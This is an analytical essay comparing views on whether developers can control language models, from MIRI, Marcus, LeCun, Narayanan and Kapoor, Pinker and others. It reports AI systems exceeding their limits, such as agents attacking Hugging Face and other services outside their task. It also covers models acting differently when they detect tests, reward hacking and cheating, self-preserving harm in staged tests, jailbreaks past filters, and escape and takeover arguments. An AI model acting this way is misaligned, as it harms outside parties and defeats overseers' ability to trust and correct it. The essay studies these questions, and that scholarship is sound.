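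MIRI's last point is that models sometimes recognize a test and behave better because of it, which makes good results harder to trust. This finding comes from staged tests, which are almost the only way to get it. It also complicates MIRI's third point, because if models act differently when they detect signs of a test, some of the bad behaviour in staged scenarios may also be specific to those scenarios.

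The memo's everyday cases support the claim that developers fail to prevent behaviour they don't want. MIRI relies mostly on staged tests for the more alarming claim that models will work against the people in charge of them.

### The argument in steps

Neither Alexander nor MIRI sets the reasoning out formally, but both seem to rely on something like this:

1. Developers try to prevent a certain behaviour.
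2. The behaviour persists in the systems they release.
3. So present methods do not steer these systems reliably.
4. The weakness will carry over to more capable systems.
5. In some of those systems, a single failure could be disastrous.
6. So developers who build such systems with present methods risk a disaster.

The failures directly support the first two premises, at least where the developer tried seriously to prevent them. Optimists mostly accept these premises too. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks alignment is going fairly well, says in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that nobody has fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking or vulnerability to attack.

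Step 3 follows only if the failures were not simply due to a lack of ability. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung tries to rule out that explanation for ChatGPT. Dung observes that avoiding a racist remark is no harder than the fluent writing the model already does. More capable models also sometimes behave worse, because they have picked up subtler patterns, including stereotypes, from their training text. Small changes to a prompt can bring out better answers, from which Dung infers that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

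The first of these reasons is convincing for slurs and dangerous recipes, since refusing takes no expertise. It is weaker for false statements, because knowing which of one's own beliefs to trust is a skill. The prompting evidence shows less than Dung thinks. Asking a model to work step by step, one of the examples, gives it more computation before it answers, so the prompt may add ability as well as reveal it.

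The argument also depends heavily on what "reliably" means. A filter that lets through one injury in 33,000 stories is reliable by the standard of most consumer products, but it fails within half an hour if the standard is that nobody can find an input that defeats it. Safety researchers insist on something close to this stricter standard because of premise 5. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one in which a single action can be catastrophic, so good average performance is not enough. Anyone who rejects premise 5 has little reason to accept the stricter standard, and could agree that every reported failure occurred while denying that developers have a serious problem.

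Premise 4 depends on how systems change as they improve, and Dung gives reasons on both sides. Misaligned products are less useful, so companies have an incentive to fix them, and a more capable model may generalize better from the feedback it gets. But a more capable model's behaviour is also harder to predict, people may be unable to check work beyond their expertise, and the model will be better at exploiting flaws in whatever its developer rewards. Greenblatt's forecasts are also mixed. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks that even experts struggle to check.

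MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives another argument for premise 4. Developers get today's models to behave by letting them fail, correcting them and trying again. MIRI argues that if a system were much more capable than people, its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it, so developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try". This could be difficult even if the system were not hiding anything. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* counts it as a separate challenge to make sure that an honest system's motivations carry over safely to situations outside its training.

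Other researchers have become less worried about the first try, because each new model has been only somewhat more capable than the last. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But Leike said in early 2026 that the work was still "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Success in correcting weaker models is some evidence against premise 4. The strength of that evidence depends on whether correction will suddenly stop working at some point, which no chatbot's record can show.

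The failures do not directly support premise 5, since none of them was a catastrophe. The premise rests on what people may one day connect these systems to and what the systems might then do. An ordinary mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe if the system controlled weapons. Dung makes a more ambitious argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down, so a misaligned system that outmatched people might permanently resist correction.

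### Whether testing could ever be enough

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks the steps above are too cautious. In January 2025 he argued in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing can show that a language model is aligned. He says a model might have learned either to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at a certain moment and lie after that. Every observation before that moment fits both rules equally well. There are endlessly many rules like the second, with different dates and triggers. Arvan holds that looking inside the network doesn't help, because that too yields only a finite set of observations.

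The argument comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, and it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

Arvan goes on to claim that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because there are so many more misaligned rules. This step assumes that all the rules are equally likely. Suppose a model behaves either well or badly in each situation, and testers have seen it behave well in *n* situations and have not checked another *m*. Then 2^*m* patterns of behaviour fit the record, and only one of them is good throughout. If all the patterns are equally likely, the chance that the model is aligned is 1 in 2^*m*, but the chance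 that it behaves well in the next situation is one half, however large *n* is. The same assumption would make past observations useless for predicting anything, including whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

The No Free Lunch theorems in machine learning rest on the same assumption. They show that, averaged over every possible pattern, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes them as a formal version of Goodman's puzzle. In practice, learning works because the patterns are not equally likely. Models trained to follow instructions mainly in English also follow them in other languages, which would be very unlikely if training picked at random among all the rules that fit its examples.

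Arvan's argument would also count against trusting people. Saul Kripke made a similar point about human beings in 1982. As *Kripkenstein's Monster* explains it, the challenge is to say what makes it true that a person means addition by "+", and not "quaddition", a rule under which 68 + 57 equals 5. Nobody concludes from this puzzle that an accountant will probably start using quaddition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the large literature on meaning and thought to which the puzzle belongs.

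Arvan partly accepts the comparison. He recommends managing AIs as societies manage people, with policing, military force and social incentives. But this only works if deterrence does, and the prediction that it will also rests on finite evidence. A model might respond to deterrence until a certain date and then stop. Arvan could reply that we have long experience of other people, who are built like us and are rarely much more powerful than the rest of us combined. That is a fair reason to trust people more than language models, but it implies that some finite evidence is better than other finite evidence, so testing is not hopeless in principle.

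A narrower but more troubling problem remains, because a system with a goal its developers would remove has a reason to conceal it until they can't, whereas emeralds have no reason to change colour. In the Alex Rider essay, Alexander imagines a journalist asking a general running for president whether he plans to become a dictator. The general replies that he loves democracy, which is little evidence of his intentions because an honest candidate and an aspiring dictator would both say it. Alexander also points out that nobody can test how an AI would behave in charge of a nuclear arsenal by putting it in charge several thousand times.

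Researchers can still reduce the uncertainty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats underdetermination as a feature of all inference from finite evidence, and recommends stating which explanations remain and what further evidence would separate them. To tell whether a model is honest or only honest in tests, researchers could compare its behaviour when it can and cannot tell it is being tested, and check both against monitored everyday use. But as Arvan says, they could not observe the model with real power over people, so they would still have to extrapolate to that case.

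Computer scientists have proved some related limits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It follows that no procedure can sort all possible AIs into aligned and misaligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI infallibly, completely and tractably all at once.

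These results rule out a universal test, but Rice's theorem also applies to banking software, and engineers still verify particular banking programs. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that developers could build provably aligned systems from provably aligned parts. Nobody trains language models that way, so for now developers must rely on the fallible kind of evidence that Arvan dismisses.

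### Blunders were not what the theory predicted

In the classic theory of AI risk, a system skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Dung mentions a version of ChatGPT that kept answering that 47 was larger than 64, which looks like a lack of skill instead. A sceptic can fairly ask why safety researchers treat such errors as confirmation of the theory.

MIRI has two answers. The first is that early AIs will be bad at dangerous skills when they first attempt them, which leads observers to dismiss that kind of danger too soon. MIRI's example is a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model with secret instructions reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. The second is that pursuing a goal and completing long tasks are nearly the same ability, because both require a system to keep going when something blocks its way and to find another route. People noticed that ChatGPT had no persistent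 goals and could not manage a large engineering project, and MIRI thinks both observations reflect the same limitation. If so, models will look more goal-directed as companies train them for longer work. Ziegler and colleagues likewise expected accidental mistakes to become rarer as systems improve, and deliberate misbehaviour to become the greater worry.

These answers explain why early blunders don't refute the theory, but they also make most blunders useless as evidence for it. If mistakes like the one about 47 and 64 disappear with greater ability, they can't show that a weakness will carry over to more capable systems, as premise 4 requires. Failures that become more skilful as models improve would be much better evidence. The o1 break-in is a plausible example, since a weaker model would have stopped when the target computer failed to start.

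A theory that gains support from such failures should lose support when the failures it predicts don't occur. Evan Hubinger, who proposed the "scary hypothesis" about Sydney, has lowered one estimate for this reason. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he puts the probability that pretraining alone would produce a coherent misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He is now more concerned about training on tasks long enough to reward a model for acquiring resources and power. Greenblatt's overselling models are not yet an example of this. Greenblatt attributes their behaviour to a mix of habits that scored well in training, and does not think they were pursuing a coherent goal of their own.

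## The deep-learning critics' case: the same diagnosis, a different cause

Gary Marcus agrees with MIRI that AI companies cannot control the systems they sell. But he doesn't think those systems have intentions, and he expects incompetence and misuse to cause harm long before any AI outwits its developers. Yann LeCun also doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence, but he is much more hopeful about what could replace them.

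### From errors to control

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, Marcus started with blunders such as ChatGPT's claim that churros are good for surgery because their compact size allows greater precision. His first prediction about GPT-4, which OpenAI had yet to release, was that it would be "reckless and hard to control". It would often do what people wanted, but they would struggle to tell in advance when it would fail. This unpredictability turns a complaint about accuracy into one about control, because engineers can work around a fault they can predict. Marcus expected, for example, that programmers could not simply connect GPT-4 to a database or a virtual assistant and get predictable results. Developers now routinely connect models to such tools, so that prediction has held up less well than the general one.

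In March 2023, Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that AI could be dangerous before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. He still thought language models had little to do with AGI. His immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", his term for unreliable software that many people use and that companies connect to the outside world. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. Marcus thought that the harm a system can do depends mainly on its access, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". He concluded that "the real issue is control". This supports premise 5 of the safety researchers' argument, that a single failure could be disastrous, without assuming superhuman machines.

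In early April, news reports said that Bing had accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an opinion article that reported the opposite. In *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, Marcus wrote that he was afraid because GPT was "too stupid", not because it was too smart. He made the same argument to the US Senate that May. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* records him telling senators that no machine could yet improve itself, and that people might never want to build a self-aware one. He has since written that he also warned them about the security risks of agents.

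Control had become Marcus's main subject by June 2025, when he called such models "dishonest, unpredictable, and potentially dangerous" in *LLMs*. One of his examples was a conversation between ChatGPT and the writer Amanda Guinzburg about her work. ChatGPT claimed to know far more about the work than it did, and probably had not opened the web links it claimed to have read. But Marcus gave more space to models that broke rules their developers had set, and concluded that "the makers can't control their own systems". That December he told an audience that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. This was close to saying that nobody could solve alignment for this kind of system, whereas in 2022 he had predicted only that it would remain unsolved.

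In July 2026, he got a much stronger example from OpenAI's agents. Instead of completing a coding benchmark, they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which recognized that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

By late September, Marcus was citing news reports of far more incidents, most with no known real-world harm (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, 2026). He wrote that he had foreseen all this, which is partly right. The warnings he reproduces from August 2025 are mainly about coding agents that leave their own users open to attack, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out attacks themselves. His June 2025 essay came closer, because it expected "real problems" once companies let models send instructions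 over the internet.

Marcus now wants these products off the market. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), published in October, compares them to a car with defective brakes. On 24 November he responded to reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he wrote that his 2022 description had been true of every model since, "hundreds of them", and that the technology had become more reckless and harder to monitor and control. He offers no measure of recklessness and no threshold for calling a model controllable, so it's hard to see what result would have counted against these claims, though his explanation of the problem is easier to test.

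### Why a rule does not bind a text predictor

Marcus thinks language models lack a world model, which is an internal record of how things are and how they change. A chess program has a simple one that stores the position of every piece, so the program can reject an illegal move before making it. In his view, a language model instead produces words that fit the context, and its developer's instructions are just part of that context.

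One of Marcus's examples at the Axios event was the instruction "don't hallucinate". To obey it, a model would have to check each statement against its knowledge and leave out any it can't support. Marcus thinks it can't, because language models "don't know what they don't know". The instruction may still make cautious wording more likely, since cautious text tends to follow such a request. But the model could then hedge correct statements and present invented ones confidently. His other example, "Don't do harm to humans", would also require the model to predict the effects of its words.

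If this is correct, most apparent disobedience is a capability failure. Marcus applied the idea to Claude in June 2025. Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone build biological weapons, but users could still get such help with some jailbreaking. He inferred that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them". These are separate claims, and jailbreaks are much better evidence for the second, because people often understand a rule and break it anyway.

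Instructions also have more effect than his examples suggest. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt made Claude Opus 5 better at handling harmful requests, and xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that Grok had followed. A written rule changes what a model is likely to do but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, which is still a serious weakness in a rule about weapons.

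The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as a failure to understand, because the agent described the limit correctly and then crossed it. Marcus could answer that the description was itself just predicted text, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its actions. But if nothing a model writes or does could count as evidence of understanding, nobody can test the claim that it doesn't understand. Marcus applied a better standard in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was impressed by something GPT-4 did. Marcus pointed out that the model didn't do it consistently, and wrote that he would have to reconsider many of his own views if it understood instructions "in a repeatable and robust way".

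In September 2026 Marcus accepted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could build world models, at least to some extent. Astra had just scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99% with a set-up adapted to it. It beat human performance on 96% of the levels. While working, it wrote a compact symbolic model of each environment, recording for example how long each mechanism was and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that Astra seemed harder to monitor than earlier systems but "more alignable, not sure why".

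Marcus's own theory could explain the improvement. If instructions fail because a model has no world model, then a system that builds one should be easier to align. But Astra would then be a counterexample to his claim that language models cannot be aligned, unless he no longer counts a system that builds symbolic models as a language model. The improvement may instead have come from something else, such as better training, since a map of a puzzle contains nothing about what the developer wants. In that case, a missing world model was probably not the main obstacle to aligning earlier systems, which would count against his explanation.

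### LeCun's alternative

LeCun objects that developers train a language model on a tiny fraction of the prompts it might receive, so they can never guarantee what it will do with the others. More fine-tuning would cover more prompts but never all of them. He also argues that small errors accumulate over a long answer. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) therefore calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He made the same demand in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

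LeCun's replacement centres on a world model, a term he uses more exactly than Marcus usually does. As he explained in a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. By applying the model repeatedly, the system can predict where a sequence of actions would lead. It then searches for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the objective that people have set. Every predicted state must also meet extra conditions, called guardrails.

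Suppose a household robot has the objective of clearing a table, and the fastest plan would swing its arm through the spot where a child is standing. The robot's world model predicts the collision, so the plan violates a guardrail and the robot moves on to the next-best plan. A clever prompt could not override the guardrail, because it is a condition on the search, unlike instructions in a system prompt, which are text that competes with other text.

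LeCun compares making AI safe to making aeroplanes safe, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he considers major harm extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly. The comparison works best for guardrails that engineers can define in physical terms, such as a speed limit near people. It is much less convincing for a rule against deceiving anyone. There is no formula for deception, so developers would have to train a network to recognize it, and the guardrail would be only as good as that network.

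Redwood's injury filter worked rather like one of LeCun's guardrails, and contractors still took less than half an hour to find passages that got past it. The planning system LeCun designed to be safe may have no human attacker, but its own search could exploit similar gaps. Among thousands of candidate plans, some will score well because the guardrail fails to recognize what is wrong with them, and a system that looks for the best score will tend to find those, which is another case of reward hacking.

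Another reason many safety researchers would find his proposal more alarming than a chatbot is that a capable planner with a fixed objective is very close to what the classic theory of AI risk describes. LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance or self-preservation, a point that the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* endorses. But Dung argues that resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without such a desire. LeCun could add a guardrail that makes the system accept being switched off, but writing one that a strong planner won't find a way around is much the same problem that the safety researchers say is unsolved.

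LeCun left Meta and co-founded a company, AMI Labs, to try to build the alternative. In 2026 he told an audience that language models are "completely useless" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. Until a planning system can do the range of work that language models do, nobody can compare how often the two kinds of system break their rules.

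### Marcus and MIRI side by side

Marcus's June 2025 essay and MIRI's memo both quote the same sentence from Anthropic's report on its staged tests, which says that models from all developers sometimes "resorted to malicious insider behaviors". Both also mention tests in which a model was prepared to let someone die. MIRI gives the conditions, which Marcus leaves out. Most of the models took deliberate actions that led to a death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with an executive's plans. Only Marcus includes Anthropic's caveat that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Since both rely on one set of experiments, their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

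MIRI and Marcus cite different Grok incidents. MIRI cites the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025. Marcus, writing the month before, cites Elon Musk calling Grok shameful after it "failed to do his bidding". In a way, Marcus's example shows lost control more clearly, because a chatbot that answers against its owner's wishes is out of his control even if its answers are true.

MIRI and Marcus explain the cause of the same test results in opposite ways. MIRI stresses Anthropic's observation that the models "reasoned their way to" harmful acts rather than stumbling into them. Marcus thinks a model that produces a threat is repeating words that people have used in similar situations. Researchers could try to distinguish between these explanations by rewriting a scenario so that it no longer resembles a familiar story but keeps the same goal and threat of replacement. If the model is mostly echoing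 stories, the bad behaviour should become much rarer. If the behaviour persists, and changes when the researchers change the goal, that would support MIRI's explanation.

Marcus and MIRI also expect different things from more capable models. Marcus repeated his prediction almost word for word in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, which describes the next model as another bull in a china shop. He expects the fault to last as long as the basic design does, however much the models improve in other ways. MIRI expects deception to grow with capability. Its argument doesn't depend on text prediction, so a new design would not reassure it if developers still trained the system by a process they could not inspect. Marcus has moved towards MIRI on this point and now says that models have become harder to control, though he mostly blames the decision to give them internet access rather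 than any increase in intelligence.

Marcus and MIRI differ most on the likely harm. Marcus worries about fraud, terrorism, propaganda and accidents with badly supervised agents. He thinks AI-generated propaganda could even help start a nuclear war. MIRI's memo mostly describes present systems, but MIRI fears a superintelligent AI that escapes control and destroys every nation, including the one that built it. In 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the later statement on extinction risk, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete".

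Marcus still rejects the claim that AI will kill all humans. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". However, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", while disagreeing about the timing.

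Some of the dispute over harm is therefore about timing. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus bet that improvements in language models were running out, but said he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong would justify preparing immediately, including with a global treaty. Astra's results suggest the chance was much higher, so by his own reasoning the case for preparing is now stronger.

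In a 2025 essay, Marcus considers four remedies. Society could keep feeding data into language models and hope, shut them down until someone understands them, make companies liable for the harm they cause, or build something else. He gave the first almost no chance of working and the next two little political chance, so he put his hopes in new systems that would be more transparent and easier to instruct. MIRI favors a coordinated halt. Marcus has since moved closer to that position. He now wants companies to withdraw agents with internet access, and the federal government to step in if necessary. He also wants independent scientific review of new models, similar to drug approval. He considers self-regulation by the companies insufficient (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

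A recall makes sense whichever camp is right about the cause, because it withdraws systems that misbehave for any reason. It doesn't make them behave better, so it is containment rather than control. A new architecture would help only if Marcus or LeCun has identified the right fault. Marcus himself gave a reason to doubt that it would help in 2023, when he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for later technology that "might well be even more difficult to control".

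### Disobedience without intentions

In the June 2025 essay, Marcus explains how he can call a system dishonest and reckless while denying that it has any intentions. He says language models don't really lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive. They "confabulate", and much of what they confabulate is false. Similarly, no model "wants" to kill anyone, but it can still issue instructions that would be deadly if someone or something carried them out.

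This is consistent, because when Marcus says a model disobeys, he means that its output doesn't match its instructions, which requires no motive. His comparison with defective brakes makes the same point, since nobody thinks a car intends to hit people. He sometimes slips into the language he warns against, and has apologized for at least one "rare lapse into anthropomorphism".

The brakes are a poor guide to what the failures will look like, however. When OpenAI's agents could not complete their benchmark as intended, they looked for another way to complete it, whereas a car whose brakes fail does not look for another road to the same destination. A chess program is a closer comparison. It presumably wants nothing, but if its opponent blocks one attack it will find another, and anyone who plays as though its moves were random malfunctions will lose. So Marcus can be right that models have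 no desires and still underestimate how persistently they may work towards a result nobody asked for. Safety researchers can judge that danger without settling whether a model wants anything, but they need to know whether it keeps adjusting its actions to reach the same end.

A second apparent tension in Marcus's position is that he feared GPT-4 for its stupidity but fears its far more capable successors even more. His emphasis on access helps explain this. If a new agent makes mistakes half as often as the old one, but companies let it take ten times as many actions, the number of mistakes rises fivefold, and some of the new actions may be more dangerous. Models could therefore become both more competent and more harmful without acquiring goals. This explains why accidents would become more common, but not why an agent that could describe the limits of its task went beyond them. In November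 2026 Marcus was still attributing such behaviour to a lack of common sense.

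## The view that unreliability is an ordinary engineering problem

Marcus wants companies to withdraw their agents from the market. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who criticised Microsoft over Bing Chat, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor acknowledge much the same failures. But they think society can deal with most of them as it has dealt with faults in cars, aircraft and trading software.

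*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electric generators brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give institutions time to find and correct faults.

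Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stop improving, but they claim that more capability need not bring more power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power. When they write that people can stay in control of AI, they mostly mean through oversight and containment. They are pessimistic about steering the models themselves, at least as a defence against misuse. They call refusal training "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix it.

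### Safety outside the model

This pessimism arises because a model often lacks the information it would need to refuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write every such email would also have to refuse ordinary office correspondence, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of known malicious sites.

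The model in this example does what its developer intended, without a jailbreak, so this is not a control failure and better control would not prevent it. The argument is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a server nobody asked it to touch, since the agent may have all the information it needs to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their essay is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that developers have to work out which belong where.

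Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from safety engineering and cybersecurity to address accidents. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets access to supplier accounts but not to payroll. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the hourly total passes a set limit. The company holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, and auditors check a sample every week. If the agent invents a supplier, the company may lose an afternoon's work rather than a large sum of money. These controls don't require an employee to approve every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requirement would either lead the employee to approve payments without checking them or make the company lose business to a less careful rival.

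Narayanan and Kapoor also blame poor testing for many failures. Epic, a health-records company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. They count Sydney as another failure of testing.

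However, some of the safeguards on their list share the weaknesses of language models. They suggest using one model to judge whether another's proposed actions are safe, but that judge can miss things, as Redwood's injury filter did. A spending limit enforced by ordinary code is much harder to bypass through persuasion, but it only works where engineers can state the danger as a number or a list of permissions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both that containment would be enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

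### Pinker, Mitchell and Bender

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, finds the catastrophe scenarios incoherent. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He argued that they also assume a machine that can outwit humanity but makes elementary mistakes about what its instructions mean. Pinker considers balancing conflicting aims part of intelligence, so in his view a machine that wrecked the world to carry out one order would not be very intelligent.

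Pinker's argument rebuts the concern that a machine will misunderstand its orders, but not the concern that it will understand them and do something else, as an OpenAI agent did when it attacked Hugging Face. Testing a system before using it may also be less safe than Pinker assumes, because the attack happened during a test.

In a 2019 essay in *The New York Times*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, responded to a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system restores the climate by getting rid of people. She doubted that a machine could be as generally intelligent as a person without the common sense to rule this out, because human abilities, values and understanding of the world depend so heavily on one another. But she has never treated a lack of common sense as reassuring in itself. In her book *Artificial Intelligence*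 (2019), she worried that people would give machines too much autonomy without understanding how they fail.

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors focus on the companies. Their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, they replied that the harms already exist and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted transparency and accountability, and thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from both. Higgins (2026) makes a similar argument about OpenAI's agents in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. Higgins thinks the word "rogue" excuses the company, since the agents appear to have had no restrictions against hacking outside servers.

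Bender's view is compatible with the claim that developers lack control. A company that sells a product whose behavior it cannot predict is responsible for the results. But blaming the company doesn't explain why the product behaved as it did, and engineers would still have to find that out before they could repair it.

Pinker relies on people being too sensible to trust an untested machine, whereas Mitchell fears that they will trust one, so their views can't simply be combined into a stronger case for calm.

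### Could an unreliable system cause a catastrophe?

None of these writers sets out the strongest argument for calm in full, but Narayanan and Kapoor come closest. It runs as follows:

1. Carrying out a catastrophe takes a long series of dependable actions.
2. Unreliable systems cannot supply them.
3. Organisations will not give much power to systems that fail often.
4. So the failures make a catastrophe less likely.

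This view holds that the errors safety researchers cite are evidence against their concerns, because a model that cannot get a legal citation right is unlikely to be able to seize a power grid.

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it notices each mistake and can retry that step once, its chance rises to about 78%. Using many agents also helps, and *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If 300 agents attempt the original task separately, without retries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, which lowers that figure, and failed attempts may alert defenders. Even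 so, unreliable parts can make up a fairly dependable system.

Long tasks have also become less of an obstacle. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), criticised Google for describing the work as coming from a single prompt, which turned out to be thousands of lines long, and for not releasing the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But Google had also needed to restart the project with new measures against cheating, after the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run.

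A deeper problem with the argument is that a model can be unreliable at doing what its developer wants and still be quite reliable at reaching some other result. Capability failures support the argument because a system that lacks skill will bungle harmful plans as well as useful ones. Control failures don't support it, because the system has the skill. ChatGPT's inability to compare 47 with 64 was a capability failure and mildly reassuring, unlike its willingness to explain hotwiring, which was a control failure.

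Any reassurance from capability failures also fades as models improve. If agents become more reliable but no easier to control, their incompetence will protect people less. Kapoor and Narayanan have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), which would help show how much of that protection is left. Progress can also be uneven. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they underplayed this "jaggedness" and so underestimated how fast models could improve at cybersecurity. A model's poor performance at one kind of work is therefore weak evidence about its ability to do damage through another.

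The first premise is true of a deliberate takeover but not of an accident. Automated trading programs are thought to have worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and none of them needed a long plan. Marcus's point about access applies here. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise an example, in which one agent controls nearly every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They answer that nobody should let one system control so much.

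### Whether organisations hold back

That answer depends on the third premise, which is a prediction about how people will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may run red lights or steal, and its owner will then switch it off and have it redesigned. They think every system will have to pass a series of such tests, each with higher stakes, before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

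They had good evidence for this in 2025. They had collected about 50 ways in which institutions use software to predict what people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of network behind language models. They also cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That survey came before agents were widely available. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson still quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and could not do any job from 2022 from start to finish.

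But an agent with a password, a payment account or an internet connection can cause harm without doing a whole job, and organisations have given these out more freely than the premise suggests. xAI let Grok keep posting publicly after its "white genocide" replies, and lawyers kept filing invented citations after *Mata v. Avianca*.

OpenAI's record is more damaging to the premise. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 became public first, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two earlier incidents that came to light later. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May and breached an Australian government health portal in June. Either OpenAI knew about these incidents by July and kept running agents with a serious fault, or it was not watching the agents closely enough to learn from the fault.

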